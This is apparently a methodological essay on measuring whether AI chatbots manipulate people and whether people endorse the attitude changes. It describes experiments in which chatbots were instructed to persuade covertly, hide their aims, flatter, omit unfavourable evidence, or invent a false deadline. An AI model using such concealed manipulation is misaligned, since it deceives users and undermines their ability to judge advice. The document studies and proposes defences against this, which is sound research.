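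Which tactics coders look for matters as much as how those tactics are defined. Karim's chatbot flattered him and left out unfavourable findings. Neither tactic is among DeepMind's eight cues, so the chatbot could get a perfect score on them. Omissions are hard to code because the coder has to notice what is missing. Supporters and opponents of the charge could agree beforehand on the ten or so findings that matter most, and coders could then tick off those the AI mentioned. Human conversations are also worth coding for comparison. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports fallacious reasoning in about one in six contributions from humans and AI alike.

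Coders should not know which group a conversation came from or how much the participant's attitude changed. A coder who knows that a participant's rating moved by 40 points will tend to find a reason in the transcript. Shuffling the groups' transcripts together and removing the ratings helps, though a coder may still guess a chatbot's instructions from its behaviour.

At least two people then code the same sample independently. The percentage on which they agree is a poor measure when a tactic is rare. Suppose each coder finds an appeal to fear in 10 of 100 messages, but they pick the same message only four times. They disagree about 12 messages and agree about 88, which looks good. Yet two coders who each picked 10 messages at random would agree about 82 on average. Krippendorff's alpha, a common statistic, corrects for this:

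alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Here it is 1 − 12/18, or about 0.33. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers want at least 0.8 before they rely on a code, and treat anything below about 0.67 as unusable.

By that standard, manipulation is very hard to code. DeepMind used a language model as the judge, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples. On a set of difficult cases, it matched human labels 57% of the time. In a small sample of these cases, agreement (alpha) was 0.15 between the experts and the model and −0.05 between the experts and laypeople. Random coding errors make a real link between cues and persuasion look weaker, so the mixed correlations may partly reflect noisy coding. Comparing the groups with different instructions avoids this problem, because the researchers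 know what instructions they gave.

Facts are easier to check. In the levers study, one model extracted 466,769 claims, and another searched the web and scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. To test this procedure, Hackenburg and colleagues had two professional fact-checkers assess 198 messages. The human and automated results correlated at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for their accuracy. These correlations would not reveal a constant bias, such as scoring every claim ten points too high. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the test provides little evidence of how well the procedure works on messages from other models.

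### Whether people argue back

A transcript also records what the participant wrote, which can show whether she questioned the AI's evidence. In Akbulut and colleagues' account of rational persuasion, the evidence has to withstand the person's own scrutiny. If she never questions anything, accurate evidence may have persuaded her without having to withstand her scrutiny.

People may scrutinise an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI has either no real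 opinion or a fixed one, so there seemed little point in trying to change its mind.

Other experiments do not show the same advantage for the AI label. Boissin and colleagues found no detectable difference when they presented the AI as an expert, and Ballot and colleagues found the human label more persuasive. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 people who discussed civil policy in Hebrew adopted the views of humans and AI to a similar degree. The topic may matter, since people may see less reason to defend their taste in exercise against a machine than their views on vaccines. Apart from labels, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI may persuade because long messages that arrive within a second leave little opportunity to object.

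Coders can count how often a participant raises an objection, asks for a source or brings up a consideration of her own. These counts are also mediators, and a participant may also raise no objections because she found the case convincing. To learn whether arguing back protects people, researchers could ask a randomly chosen group of participants to write down one objection before each reply.

### When the two criteria disagree

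Checking the means of persuasion can give the opposite result to the endorsement test. For example, Omar has put off a bowel cancer test for years when a chatbot exaggerates his risk and tells him, falsely, that free tests end on Friday. He gets tested and comes to think that screening is worthwhile. The chatbot's methods fail the check, but Omar's new attitude passes the endorsement test, because he is still glad the chatbot persuaded him after learning exactly what it did. Nadia supports her colleagues' strike until an AI answers her questions with accurate figures, including some that help the strikers' case, and she turns against it. The AI's methods pass the check, but Nadia's new attitude fails the endorsement test. She accepts every figure, yet once she knows how her view changed, she wants to go back to supporting the strike and stand by her colleagues.

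The best argument for checking the means is that people are bad at noticing when they have been manipulated. In DeepMind's policy experiments, participants rated the chatbot's helpfulness at 4.24 out of 5 when it had instructions to manipulate and 4.25 when it did not. Researchers can reveal what happened, but participants still judge it with attitudes that the AI may have shaped. Developers can also examine a model's methods before releasing it, without waiting for people to regret anything. Omar's good result doesn't make the lie about Friday acceptable, because the chatbot would have told him the same lie if the test had been useless.

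The first argument for relying on people's endorsement is that someone has to decide what counts as manipulative when writing the codebook. If experts and laypeople agree no better than chance on hard cases, the label "manipulative" may mostly reflect who did the coding. The codebook also cannot include what matters to Nadia, for whom loyalty may outweigh the employer's accounts. Even accurate evidence can overwhelm someone, as 37 claims in 15 minutes might, and that person is better placed than a coder to object.

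Neither criterion can replace the other, so researchers should report both, with the number of participants in each of the four combinations. These counts are descriptive, because nobody randomised which cues each participant encountered. For a causal comparison, researchers can use the design with four congestion charge chatbots and compare the withdrawn shift, W, after fair and misleading conversations.

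Researchers should examine cases where the two criteria disagree before publishing. Omar's approval means more if he knew that the Friday deadline was invented, so the report should include the exact wording of the reveal. Researchers should also reread Nadia's conversation for anything the codebook missed, such as a one-sided choice of figures. If they find nothing, they should report a change that she does not endorse, but not call it manipulation. Averaging the two criteria into a single score would give Omar and Nadia the same middling mark and hide the fact that only Omar's chatbot lied.

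## Finding out whether people know that they changed

Asking Karim "Did the AI change your mind, and are you glad?" may not show whether he endorses his move from 40 to 55. He would probably say no to the first question, but that wouldn't mean he rejects the change, because he doesn't know that he made it. If he says yes to both, he may believe that he started at 52, in which case he has approved a change of only 3 points instead of 15.

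To answer well, Karim would need to know what he used to think and how much of the change the AI caused, and people are bad at judging both. Noticing that an AI is trying to persuade them, as when a shopping assistant favours sponsored products, doesn't help much either, because people can spot the attempt without realising that it worked.

### Remembering an old opinion

Goethals and Reckman ran the classic experiment in 1973. They asked high school students about a variety of social issues, including bussing children to integrate schools by race, according to PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*. A couple of weeks later, the students discussed bussing in small groups that agreed on the subject, except for one member who was working for the researchers and argued strongly for the other side. The students' opinions shifted towards that person's position. When they tried to recall their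 original answers, they remembered them as closer to their new opinions than to what they had actually said.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, found the same pattern with a written text. They asked psychology students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, then invited those with firm views to a session 7 to 11 weeks later. In that session, 128 students read a review of the research that was randomly assigned to argue for one side or the other. The researchers rescored the nine-point scale so that 1 was the firmest version of a student's initial view and 9 was the firmest opposite view. Among students who read a text against their own belief, the average rose from 2.23 at the start to 4.02 after reading, a change of 1.79 points. When asked what they had answered at the beginning of the semester, these students gave an average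 of 3.58, so they remembered a change of only 0.44 points.

Some of that was probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had invited only students with firm views. Students who read a text supporting their own side also became 0.42 points more moderate, and they misremembered their first answer by the same amount. Subtracting these figures leaves a shift of 1.37 points and a recall error of 0.93, so the students' faulty recall hid about two-thirds of the shift from them. A second experiment with 117 students gave a similar result.

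People may misremember their earlier opinions because they assume their opinions are stable and infer the old ones from what they think now. They may also do so because the arguments they have just read are the easiest to recall. Wolfe and Williams could not distinguish between these explanations. They did find that students who remembered the text better were no better at recalling their old belief, so recruiting more attentive participants probably won't solve the problem.

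People also report changes that did not happen. Wolfe and Williams point to research on whether reading arguments from both sides makes people more extreme. This effect usually appears when researchers ask participants to describe their own change, but usually not when they compare ratings from before and after the reading.

Bem and McConnell's 1970 experiment on forgotten attitudes is less secure evidence because it had people argue against their own views. *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that a replication with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 labs has raised doubts about that method. The experiments with group discussions and one-sided texts do not depend on it.

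### Defending an answer one never gave

Research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another, suggests that Karim could explain at length why he supports the congestion charge even if the opinion isn't really his.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements on a clipboard. One statement said that governments ought to be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The original wording was on a lightly glued slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when participants turned the page. The same statement was underneath, with "forbidden" changed to "permitted". The rating stayed in place, so it now meant the opposite. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers,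 two of which had been reversed.

Participants either corrected a reversal or claimed afterwards to have felt that something was wrong in just under half of cases, and 69% of them missed at least one reversal. Having a strong opinion helped only somewhat. When the original rating was at the very end of the scale, participants still missed almost a third of the reversals. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged the participants' arguments, and by their unanimous judgement 53% of participants argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once.

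Perhaps these people were only being polite, or had no real opinion to begin with. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the false answers had a lasting effect on people's attitudes. In two experiments with 140 and 232 people, participants rated political proposals on a tablet, and the software secretly moved two of their answers across the midpoint of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the false answers as their own. The researchers told them about the manipulation only after a second session, about a week later.

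By then, 41% of the false answers that participants had accepted in the first experiment, and 47% in the second, were still on the false side of the midpoint. For answers that the software had left alone, the figures were 12% and 17%. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because people mostly accepted false answers on subjects where they had felt less sure. A fairer comparison also includes the answers that participants corrected, because the software selected the proposals to alter at random. It shows a smaller but real effect. Without any supporting arguments, false feedback moved ratings by about 12 or 13 points out of 100 within minutes, and by roughly 5 and 7 points a week later.

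Strandberg and colleagues also had half of the participants explain each answer, while the rest only read it out. Among accepted false answers, explaining added about 10 points to the immediate shift. With the corrected answers included, it added only about 3 points, which could have been chance. It is still sensible to collect all the ratings before asking anyone for reasons, because giving reasons might strengthen the attitude being measured.

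None of this proves that the old opinion is gone. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, a 2014 paper on altered sympathy ratings, participants recalled their exact original rating about 46% of the time, whether or not the researchers had altered it. They recalled the false rating as their own in only 2.7% of the altered cases. People can apparently fail to object to a false answer and still remember the true one, so researchers who want to know what participants remember have to ask them directly.

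### Influence that people do not feel

A person can remember her old opinion accurately and still be wrong about why it changed. Most users of the biased writing assistants denied that the suggestions had influenced them, and earlier experiments with AI advice show how to check whether such denials are accurate.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked Americans whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Each participant first read an answer from ChatGPT, chosen at random to argue for or against the sacrifice. The advice shifted participants' judgements in the direction it argued. Yet when asked whether they would have made the same judgement without it, 80 per cent said yes. From these replies the researchers worked out the judgement each participant claimed she would have made without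 the advice. If people could discount the advice correctly, these claimed judgements would have been the same on average in both groups, because participants were assigned at random. But the claimed judgements also differed in the direction of the advice, generally by about as much as the real ones did.

Fewer participants said that the others would have judged the same without advice (67%) than said so of themselves. The experiment's weakness is its selection of participants. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only 767, excluding everyone who could not say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this in advance, but selection after the exposure can unbalance the groups. The remaining participants did know what the chatbot had told them, and most still thought it had made no difference.

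People who say that AI advice didn't influence them are sometimes right. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) extended this work to 1,925 people and found that the advice changed some decisions but not others. For instance, advice to take a small reward at once had no effect. People's reports of influence therefore mean little unless they can be compared with a measured change in their decisions.

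People may also notice influence mainly when they approve of it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had 120 people estimate what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right. Participants worked with one algorithm that was always correct and another that overestimated by about 25 points on average. They gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so any change could not be due to copying. The accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate and the biased one made them more biased, to about the same degree when measured on a common scale. Yet participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Some may have taken "influenced" to mean "helped". Judging dots is very different from judging a road toll, but a questionnaire about the congestion charge could have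 the same ambiguity.

Answers to the second half of the question, "are you glad?", can also mislead. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave 85 students a fictitious AI to help them classify images of tissue as diseased or healthy. It was right on 50 images and wrong on 10, all of one type. Students with the AI misclassified 2.21 of those ten on average, against 0.69 for students working alone. Students whom the AI misled more often also rated it as more helpful (a correlation of 0.54) and more accurate (0.56). The errors need not have caused the good opinion, since trusting students may have followed the AI more. Either way, a researcher who used satisfaction to measure endorsement would have found the most endorsement among the students the AI had misled most.

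### Comparing memory with the record

The remedy is a recorded baseline, the participant's own answer from before the exposure, stored where she cannot see it. After the exposure the questions come in this order:

1. How do you rate the congestion charge today, from 0 to 100?
2. What number did you give when we first asked you?
3. Have you become more favourable since then, less favourable, or neither?
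4. What number would you have given today if you had not had the conversation?

The current rating comes first because the other questions reveal that the study is about change. Wolfe and Williams took away the sheet with the current rating before handing out the recall question, and an online survey can disable the back button for the same purpose. They report that reversing the order in a later experiment made no difference, which eases the concern that stating a current opinion pulls the remembered one towards it.

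A person's recall error is their recalled baseline minus their recorded baseline. Karim's recorded baseline is 40. If he recalls it as 52, his recall error is 12 points. He finished at 55, so he would remember only 3 points of his 15-point change, and the other 12 are his recall error.

Karim's error alone doesn't show that the AI affected his memory. His 40 may have been an unusually low answer on a bad day, in which case recalling a higher number is partly correct. The control group takes care of this, as it did for the shift itself:

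| | Exposed group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded baseline | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Final rating | 52 | 43 | 9 |
| Recalled baseline | 48 | 42 | 6 |
| Recall error (recalled − recorded) | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Remembered change (final − recalled) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The exposure shifted attitudes by 9 points on average, but participants remembered a shift of only 3, so they were unaware of the other 6. Recall errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, so it also helps to report the typical size of the errors regardless of direction. Paying participants a small amount for accurate recall would help separate those who have forgotten their earlier attitudes from those who don't want to look inconsistent.

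The question about direction is included because people may remember which way their ratings moved after forgetting the numbers. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, a 2025 study of how people rated working from home, found that recalled scores were inaccurate but may still have shown correctly whether things had got better or worse. A participant who gets the number wrong but correctly says "more favourable" knows something about her change, and so has something to endorse or reject.

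The last question measures perceived influence in points, using Krügel and colleagues' check. If the exposed group correctly judged the AI's influence on them, their answers would average 43, the same as the control group's final rating. If their answers averaged 50 instead, they would be attributing 2 points of change to the AI when it caused 9.

This can only be a claim about the group. If 80% of the exposed participants say that the conversation had no effect on them, they could all be right, provided the other 20% moved by 45 points each. That is hard to believe, but comparing the people who reported no effect with the control group would not settle it, because they sorted themselves into that category after the exposure. Using everyone's answer to the fourth question avoids this selection problem. The control group should also get that question about its chat on gardening, since some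 people will say that any conversation influenced them.

### What a baseline question costs

Asking for an opinion beforehand can affect the shift being measured. Karim may remember writing 40 and stay near it to seem consistent, which makes the measured shift too small. Or the question may alert him to the subject of the study, so he argues with the chatbot more than he otherwise would. The question could also make the shift larger, if it gets him thinking about a charge he had never considered.

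It is hard to say how large these effects are in AI studies. *Practice testing enhances learning but not attitude change from persuasive texts*, a 2025 paper, reports that answering factual questions before a persuasive text did not increase attitude change. This is weak evidence that asking questions beforehand does not, in general, make people's attitudes change more. But every group in the paper's two experiments also rated its attitudes beforehand, so the experiments could not isolate the effect of the attitude questions themselves.

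The simplest remedy is to collect opinions well before the experiment, as the writing-assistant experiment on four topics did, weeks beforehand. The delay adds ordinary forgetting and real changes of opinion to the recall error, though the control group shows how large these effects are. Some participants will also fail to return, so researchers should assign people to groups at the second session, when earlier dropouts can no longer unbalance the groups.

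Filler items make it harder for participants to tell which question the study is about. Wolfe and Williams placed their key question in a long survey that served several unrelated experiments. Strandberg and colleagues mixed six repeated statements with six new ones and told participants that the questionnaire drew statements at random, so some might repeat. Researchers can also ask participants to recall two or three of their filler answers. Karim's error in recalling his answer on school meals, which the chatbot never mentioned, gives some idea of how well he remembers his opinions in general.

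Neither remedy shows whether the baseline question still had an effect. To find out, researchers can leave the question out for a randomly chosen part of both the exposed group and the control group, which is called the Solomon four-group design. If the shift is 9 points among people who answered the baseline question and 12 among those who did not, answering it probably made attitudes shift less. As with the withdrawn shift, only a large study will detect a difference of 3 points.

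People who were not asked the baseline question can still help test memory. They were chosen at random, so their true starting average should be close to the 40 recorded for everyone else. If those exposed to the AI recall a starting average of 48, and those not exposed recall 42, the AI has changed what people believe they used to think. Having written down an earlier answer cannot explain the difference.

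## Revealing the influence and measuring again

Karim cannot judge a change if he misremembers it and doesn't know its cause, so the researchers have to tell him how his attitude changed and why. Participants usually read the required debriefing on the last page, after the final measurement. Researchers could use the debriefing to reveal the influence and then ask for the rating again, but few of the experiments described so far did this.

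### Keeping the book or taking the dollar

Salvi and colleagues did measure again, in a study of shopping. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. After the study, each participant would receive the book they had chosen. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

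Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed promoted books first. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models and showed them five books at a time, starting with the promoted one. In one group the chatbot described all five neutrally, and in another it tried to persuade people to choose the promoted book. A third chatbot group got the persuasive chatbot along with a warning and "Sponsored" labels. In the fourth, the persuasive chatbot was also told to keep people from noticing the persuasion.

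Participants then decided whether to keep their book or swap it for a $1 bonus. Finally, the researchers explained the purpose of the experiment, showed them which books the system had promoted, and offered them the same choice again.

| | Chose a promoted book | Kept the book before the reveal | Kept it after the reveal | Switched from book to cash | Switched from cash to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
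| Search page | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 people | 5 people |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 | 1 |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 | 5 |
| Persuasive, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 | 3 |
| Persuasive, avoiding notice | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 | 3 |

The share who kept their book fell by 5.2 points after open persuasion and by 1.2 points after search. These figures understate the reaction, because only people who had kept their book could give it up. In the persuasive group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book, or one in six, changed their minds. In the search group, 10 of about 133 did, or one in thirteen. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by the choices the chatbot had talked them into.

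The measure has one clear advantage over a rating scale, because a participant who changes her answer to please the researchers or punish the chatbot has to give up a book that she had just preferred to a dollar.

### Why the five points are hard to interpret

The chatbot influenced which book people chose, but the second decision was about whether that book was worth more than a dollar. Suppose a reader would have picked a detective novel, and the chatbot talked her into a promoted thriller. After the reveal she wishes she had the detective novel, but she can't switch to it. The thriller is still worth more than a dollar to her, so she keeps it and counts as someone who stood by her choice. In the persuasive group, 62% had already taken the dollar and had no book to give back. The chatbot had a 39-point effect on choices, but the experiment can't show how much of that effect people would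 have reversed. Measuring that would require participants to choose again from the same books.

Every participant also got the reveal, so nobody knows how many would have switched just because they were asked twice. The search group is a partial substitute. Subtracting its fall from the persuasive group's leaves 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7 to 7.3. But the search group didn't use a chatbot, so some of that difference could reflect annoyance with the chatbot.

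The neutral chatbot is a closer comparison. It hardly influenced anyone, since its users chose promoted books about as often as people who searched, yet they became 3.2 points less likely to keep their books after the reveal. The persuasive group fell by only 2 points more, and the interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 5. Much of the reaction may therefore have been to learning that the chatbot favoured some books, whether or not it had changed anyone's choice.

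People in the group with the warning and labels could already see which books were sponsored, so they should have learned less from the reveal, yet their keeping rate fell by 5.0 points. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the debriefing was more informative than the labels because it presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI. This is plausible because only 40% of the group said they had noticed any bias. But hearing about manipulation may also make people feel they ought to give the book back.

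### Hidden aims in everyday advice

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 British and American adults ask GPT-4o for advice on an everyday matter, such as whether to start investing. In some groups the chatbot had a hidden aim, which was either harmful (to benefit a company, for instance by steering people towards risky investments) or prosocial (to benefit the user). Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Their ratings moved by nearly 16 points on average, in one direction or the other. The researchers told participants about the hidden aim only after collecting the second rating.

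Asking people for one more rating after revealing the chatbot's aim would have made this a very informative test of endorsement, because the chatbot concealed helpful aims as well as harmful ones. If people had moved back toward their original ratings equally far after learning of either kind of aim, they would probably have been objecting to the secrecy. If they had moved back only after learning of a harmful aim, they would have been judging the aim itself.

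In the experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 American participants talked with a chatbot whose hidden aim was always harmful. About half used an interface that exposed the manipulation as it happened. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice appeared, and from then on a small tag marked each reply that put emotional, cognitive or social pressure on the user. Participants could open a reply to see the phrase in question, an explanation of the tactic and the aim it might serve. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. Participants did not rate their beliefs just before the notice appeared, so it is unclear how much of this reduction came from reversing earlier changes and how much from preventing new ones.

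After the final belief rating, both groups learned in a partial debriefing that the chatbot had instructions to manipulate them, and what its aim was. They then rated its advice again, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| | No live disclosure, before and after the debriefing | Live disclosure, before and after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
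| The advice was biased | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
| I plan to act on at least some of it | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

People who learned of the manipulation only at the end lowered their opinion of the advice, but they still thought more highly of it than people who had known during the conversation. Telling people afterward may therefore be less effective than telling them during the conversation. However, the disclosures during the conversation also explained particular phrases, while the debriefing gave a general account, so the difference may be due to the detail rather than the timing.

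Ratings of advice also can't replace ratings of the belief, because someone can call investment advice biased and still believe that risky investments pay off. Participants did report how much the news had changed their opinion, and those who had seen the disclosures gave similar answers to those who had not. In their comments, people who had seen the disclosures more often said that the news confirmed a suspicion, while the others more often said that it was new to them. But the question about opinion change covered both the agent "and/or" its information, so a high rating may mean only that someone had come to dislike the chatbot.

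### Telling people beforehand

Transparency rules usually aim to inform people before the influence begins. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested that kind of notice in the week before the rule took effect. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent AI label and by 12.6 points among people who saw no label. Their analysis rules out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

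Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it. But it gave them no new information, since at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, said that they had talked to an AI chatbot.

The participants who saw the chatbot's instructions got the same label, but also learned what the chatbot was instructed to persuade them to support, how it would argue, and that it was told to hide its purpose. These additional facts reduced persuasion by about 7 points compared with the label alone. The experiment tested the three facts only together, so it can't show which of them made the difference.

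A much vaguer message appears to work about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. The message warned that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that a model may emphasise one side of an issue. It reduced the change in political attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the AI would take made no detectable difference.

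In a debate, the AI's side soon becomes obvious even if no one reveals it. People may not notice it when the AI suggests how to finish their own sentences, which could help explain why neither a warning nor a debriefing reduced the attitude shift among users of the biased writing assistant.

### Weighing the arguments or dismissing them all

A warning that halves a chatbot's persuasive effect may help people resist influence they would reject if they understood it. It may also lead them to ignore good and bad arguments alike. If someone dismisses everything a chatbot tells her, that doesn't show that she objects to a particular change in her attitude, because she never considered whether the new view was right.

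In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the warning caused no detectable fall in people's trust in generative AI. The estimated change was a loss of 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from a loss of 2.4 to a gain of 0.7. So the warning did not turn people against AI in general, although they may still have dismissed everything this particular AI told them. The first experiment also randomized whether the AI used facts or emotional appeals, and the warning's effect did not vary detectably by strategy or topic. This is consistent with people dismissing everything the AI said, but it is weak evidence, because factual arguments can be poor and emotional appeals can be fair.

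Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that their disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies. If people had judged each case on its merits, one might expect no reduction for some well-supported policies. But the statistical method pulls the estimates for individual policies towards the average, which hides some of the differences between them. People also reported arguing back more after seeing the instructions, which suggests that they were thinking about the arguments, though perhaps only about how to rebut them.

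The debunking experiments offer some evidence that people don't dismiss everything an AI says when they know it is trying to influence them. Believers in conspiracy theories who knew that the AI would try to change their minds still lowered their belief ratings almost as much as those who didn't know. Good evidence seems to remain fairly persuasive after a warning, at least when it concerns a factual belief.

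Researchers can settle this by varying the quality of the arguments, as psychologists who study persuasion often do. Suppose two chatbots have the same instruction to win support for the congestion charge. One gives complete and accurate evidence from several cities. The other relies on an anecdote about a single street and a survey of twelve shopkeepers. Researchers randomly assign people to one of the two chatbots, then reveal only the shared instruction to half of each group. Those people all read the same text, so if one group withdraws more support than the other, only the arguments can explain the difference.

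| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Shift without a reveal | 12 points | 8 points |
| Surviving shift if people weigh the arguments | 11 | 2 |
| Surviving shift if people dismiss half of everything | 6 | 4 |

If people weigh the arguments, they withdraw 1 point after strong arguments and 6 after weak ones. If they discount everything by half, they withdraw 6 points after strong arguments and 4 after weak ones. In that second case, comparing only points could suggest that people object more to strong arguments, even though they discount both kinds equally. Researchers should therefore plan to also compare the share of the original change that people withdraw. For that share to be meaningful, the weak arguments must still persuade enough people.

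Researchers could distinguish reasonable distrust of the chatbot's figures from an objection to the new view by telling a randomly chosen part of the group which figures independent fact-checkers had confirmed. If support for the charge then rises again, people had been doubting the figures rather than objecting to the view.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People can also keep a new view for no good reason, as Ross, Lepper and Hubbard showed in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975). They asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, then told some that they had done very well and others that they had done badly. The researchers later explained that they had decided these results in advance, without looking at anyone's answers. Students who had been told they did well still thought better of their performance and ability than those who had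 been told they did badly.

This is belief perseverance, the survival of a belief after the evidence for it has been withdrawn. One explanation is that people find their own reasons for the belief. A student who hears that she is good at spotting real notes may remember that friends often confide in her. When the researchers withdraw the score, she still has the memory, which still seems to be evidence of her talent. Hurt or flattered pride cannot fully explain the effect, because in a second experiment, observers who watched a student receive the false score and then learn that it was false also kept their first impression of her.

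The second experiment also tested a fuller debriefing. The researchers not only explained that the results were false but also described perseverance and how it might affect the student. This generally removed students' false beliefs about themselves.

Perseverance, rather than endorsement, could plausibly explain a shift that survives the reveal. While talking to the chatbot, Karim may have remembered how loud his street was last summer, and he still has that memory after the reveal discredits the chatbot. The students' scores were invented, so any difference that remained between the groups was a mistake. But Karim's street really is loud, and he may decide that this is a good reason to support the charge even though an AI led him to think of it.

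Ross and colleagues' fuller debriefing suggests a way to tell endorsement from perseverance. In both the exposed and control groups, researchers can randomly assign half of the people who get the reveal to also get an explanation of perseverance. Suppose the control group averages 50 throughout, and the exposed group averages 60 without a reveal, 56 after a plain one and 53 after one that explains perseverance. The remaining shift is then 6 points with the plain reveal but only 3 with the fuller one, so half of what looked like endorsement disappears once people know about perseverance. Since the explanation can sound like a request to return to the earlier view, it should also mention that people often have good reasons to keep a recently adopted view.

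### Competing explanations and how to test them

The formula gives the sizes of the surviving and withdrawn parts of the total shift, but each part has several possible explanations, most of which lead to different predictions.

| Result | Possible explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| The shift survives | People endorse the change | They can name reasons that they still accept, and learning about perseverance makes little difference |
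| | Perseverance | The shift shrinks when the reveal explains perseverance |
| | The reveal was too vague, or people did not believe it | The shift shrinks when people see the instructions and their own conversation |
| The shift vanishes | People reject the change | They withdraw a larger share after weak arguments than after strong ones |
| | Resentment | They also turn against things that the AI never discussed |
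| | Demand effects | Their ratings follow hints about what the researchers expect |

Researchers can test for resentment by also measuring support for something else the campaign behind the chatbot favors. They could tell every participant that the campaign also supports a new tram line, which the chatbot never mentions. If the reveal also lowers exposed people's support for the tram, they are probably reacting to the campaign. If it lowers only their support for the charge, that is better evidence that they object to how they came to their view of the charge. The test would miss resentment that people direct only at the charge, so it can confirm resentment more easily than rule it out.

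Demand effects are easier to measure. Before the final rating, researchers could tell a random half of the participants that some people in earlier studies kept their new view, and tell the other half that some people returned to their old one, since both statements can be true. If the two halves' ratings differ by 1 point on average, hints of this strength are unlikely to explain why participants withdrew a 4-point shift. If they differ by 5 points, the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether participants endorsed the shift.

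Several explanations can be right at once, for different people or even for the same person. Perseverance might preserve 3 points of the shift that people would otherwise have dropped, while resentment removes 3 points that they would otherwise have kept. The surviving shift would then be the same size as if everyone had judged the matter calmly, even though hardly anyone had. This is a good reason to include more than one of these tests, even if a small study can't include them all.

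### Writing the reveal

For Karim, a reveal might read like this:

> The AI you talked to had instructions to win your support for the congestion charge and to hide this aim from you. The instructions are below, and we have marked the places in your conversation where it followed them. It also left out four of the ten main research findings on congestion charges, all of them unfavourable to the charge. You rated the charge at 40 before the conversation and at 55 after it. In an earlier study, this AI raised people's ratings by 9 points on average, but we cannot tell how much of your own change it caused. After reading this, some people keep their new view, some return to their old one and some end up in between. We are interested in whatever you think now.

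The chatbot's exact instructions are worth including in the disclosure because they are hard to misunderstand and leave less room for doubt. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed theirs on a card that also included the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." Participants had to wait at least 10 seconds before continuing.

The marked passages connect the instructions to what the participant read. In interviews with 12 people who tried an early version of the DISARM interface, one said the chatbot had seemed to be pushing, but only the tags made clear how. The interviewees rarely used a panel that listed every tactic in detail, and some found it overwhelming. Researchers should therefore put the essentials of a reveal on one page, let people open the rest, and record what each person opens.

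Marking passages reliably is difficult. The tags in *DISARM* came from the plan the chatbot wrote before each reply. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies without that plan, they agreed only moderately, and an automatic classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. Researchers who can't record such a plan should mark only clear cases, because a participant who finds one unfair mark may stop believing the others.

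People also can't tell from a list of tactics how much their attitudes changed. Shen and colleagues scored their 1,035 conversations on nine existing measures of persuasion, manipulation and related qualities. Only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, was detectably related to the size of the belief change, with a correlation of just 0.14. Karim therefore needs to see his two ratings. Seeing his old rating of 40 may draw his next answer towards it, so researchers could withhold the old rating from a random half of participants to measure this effect.

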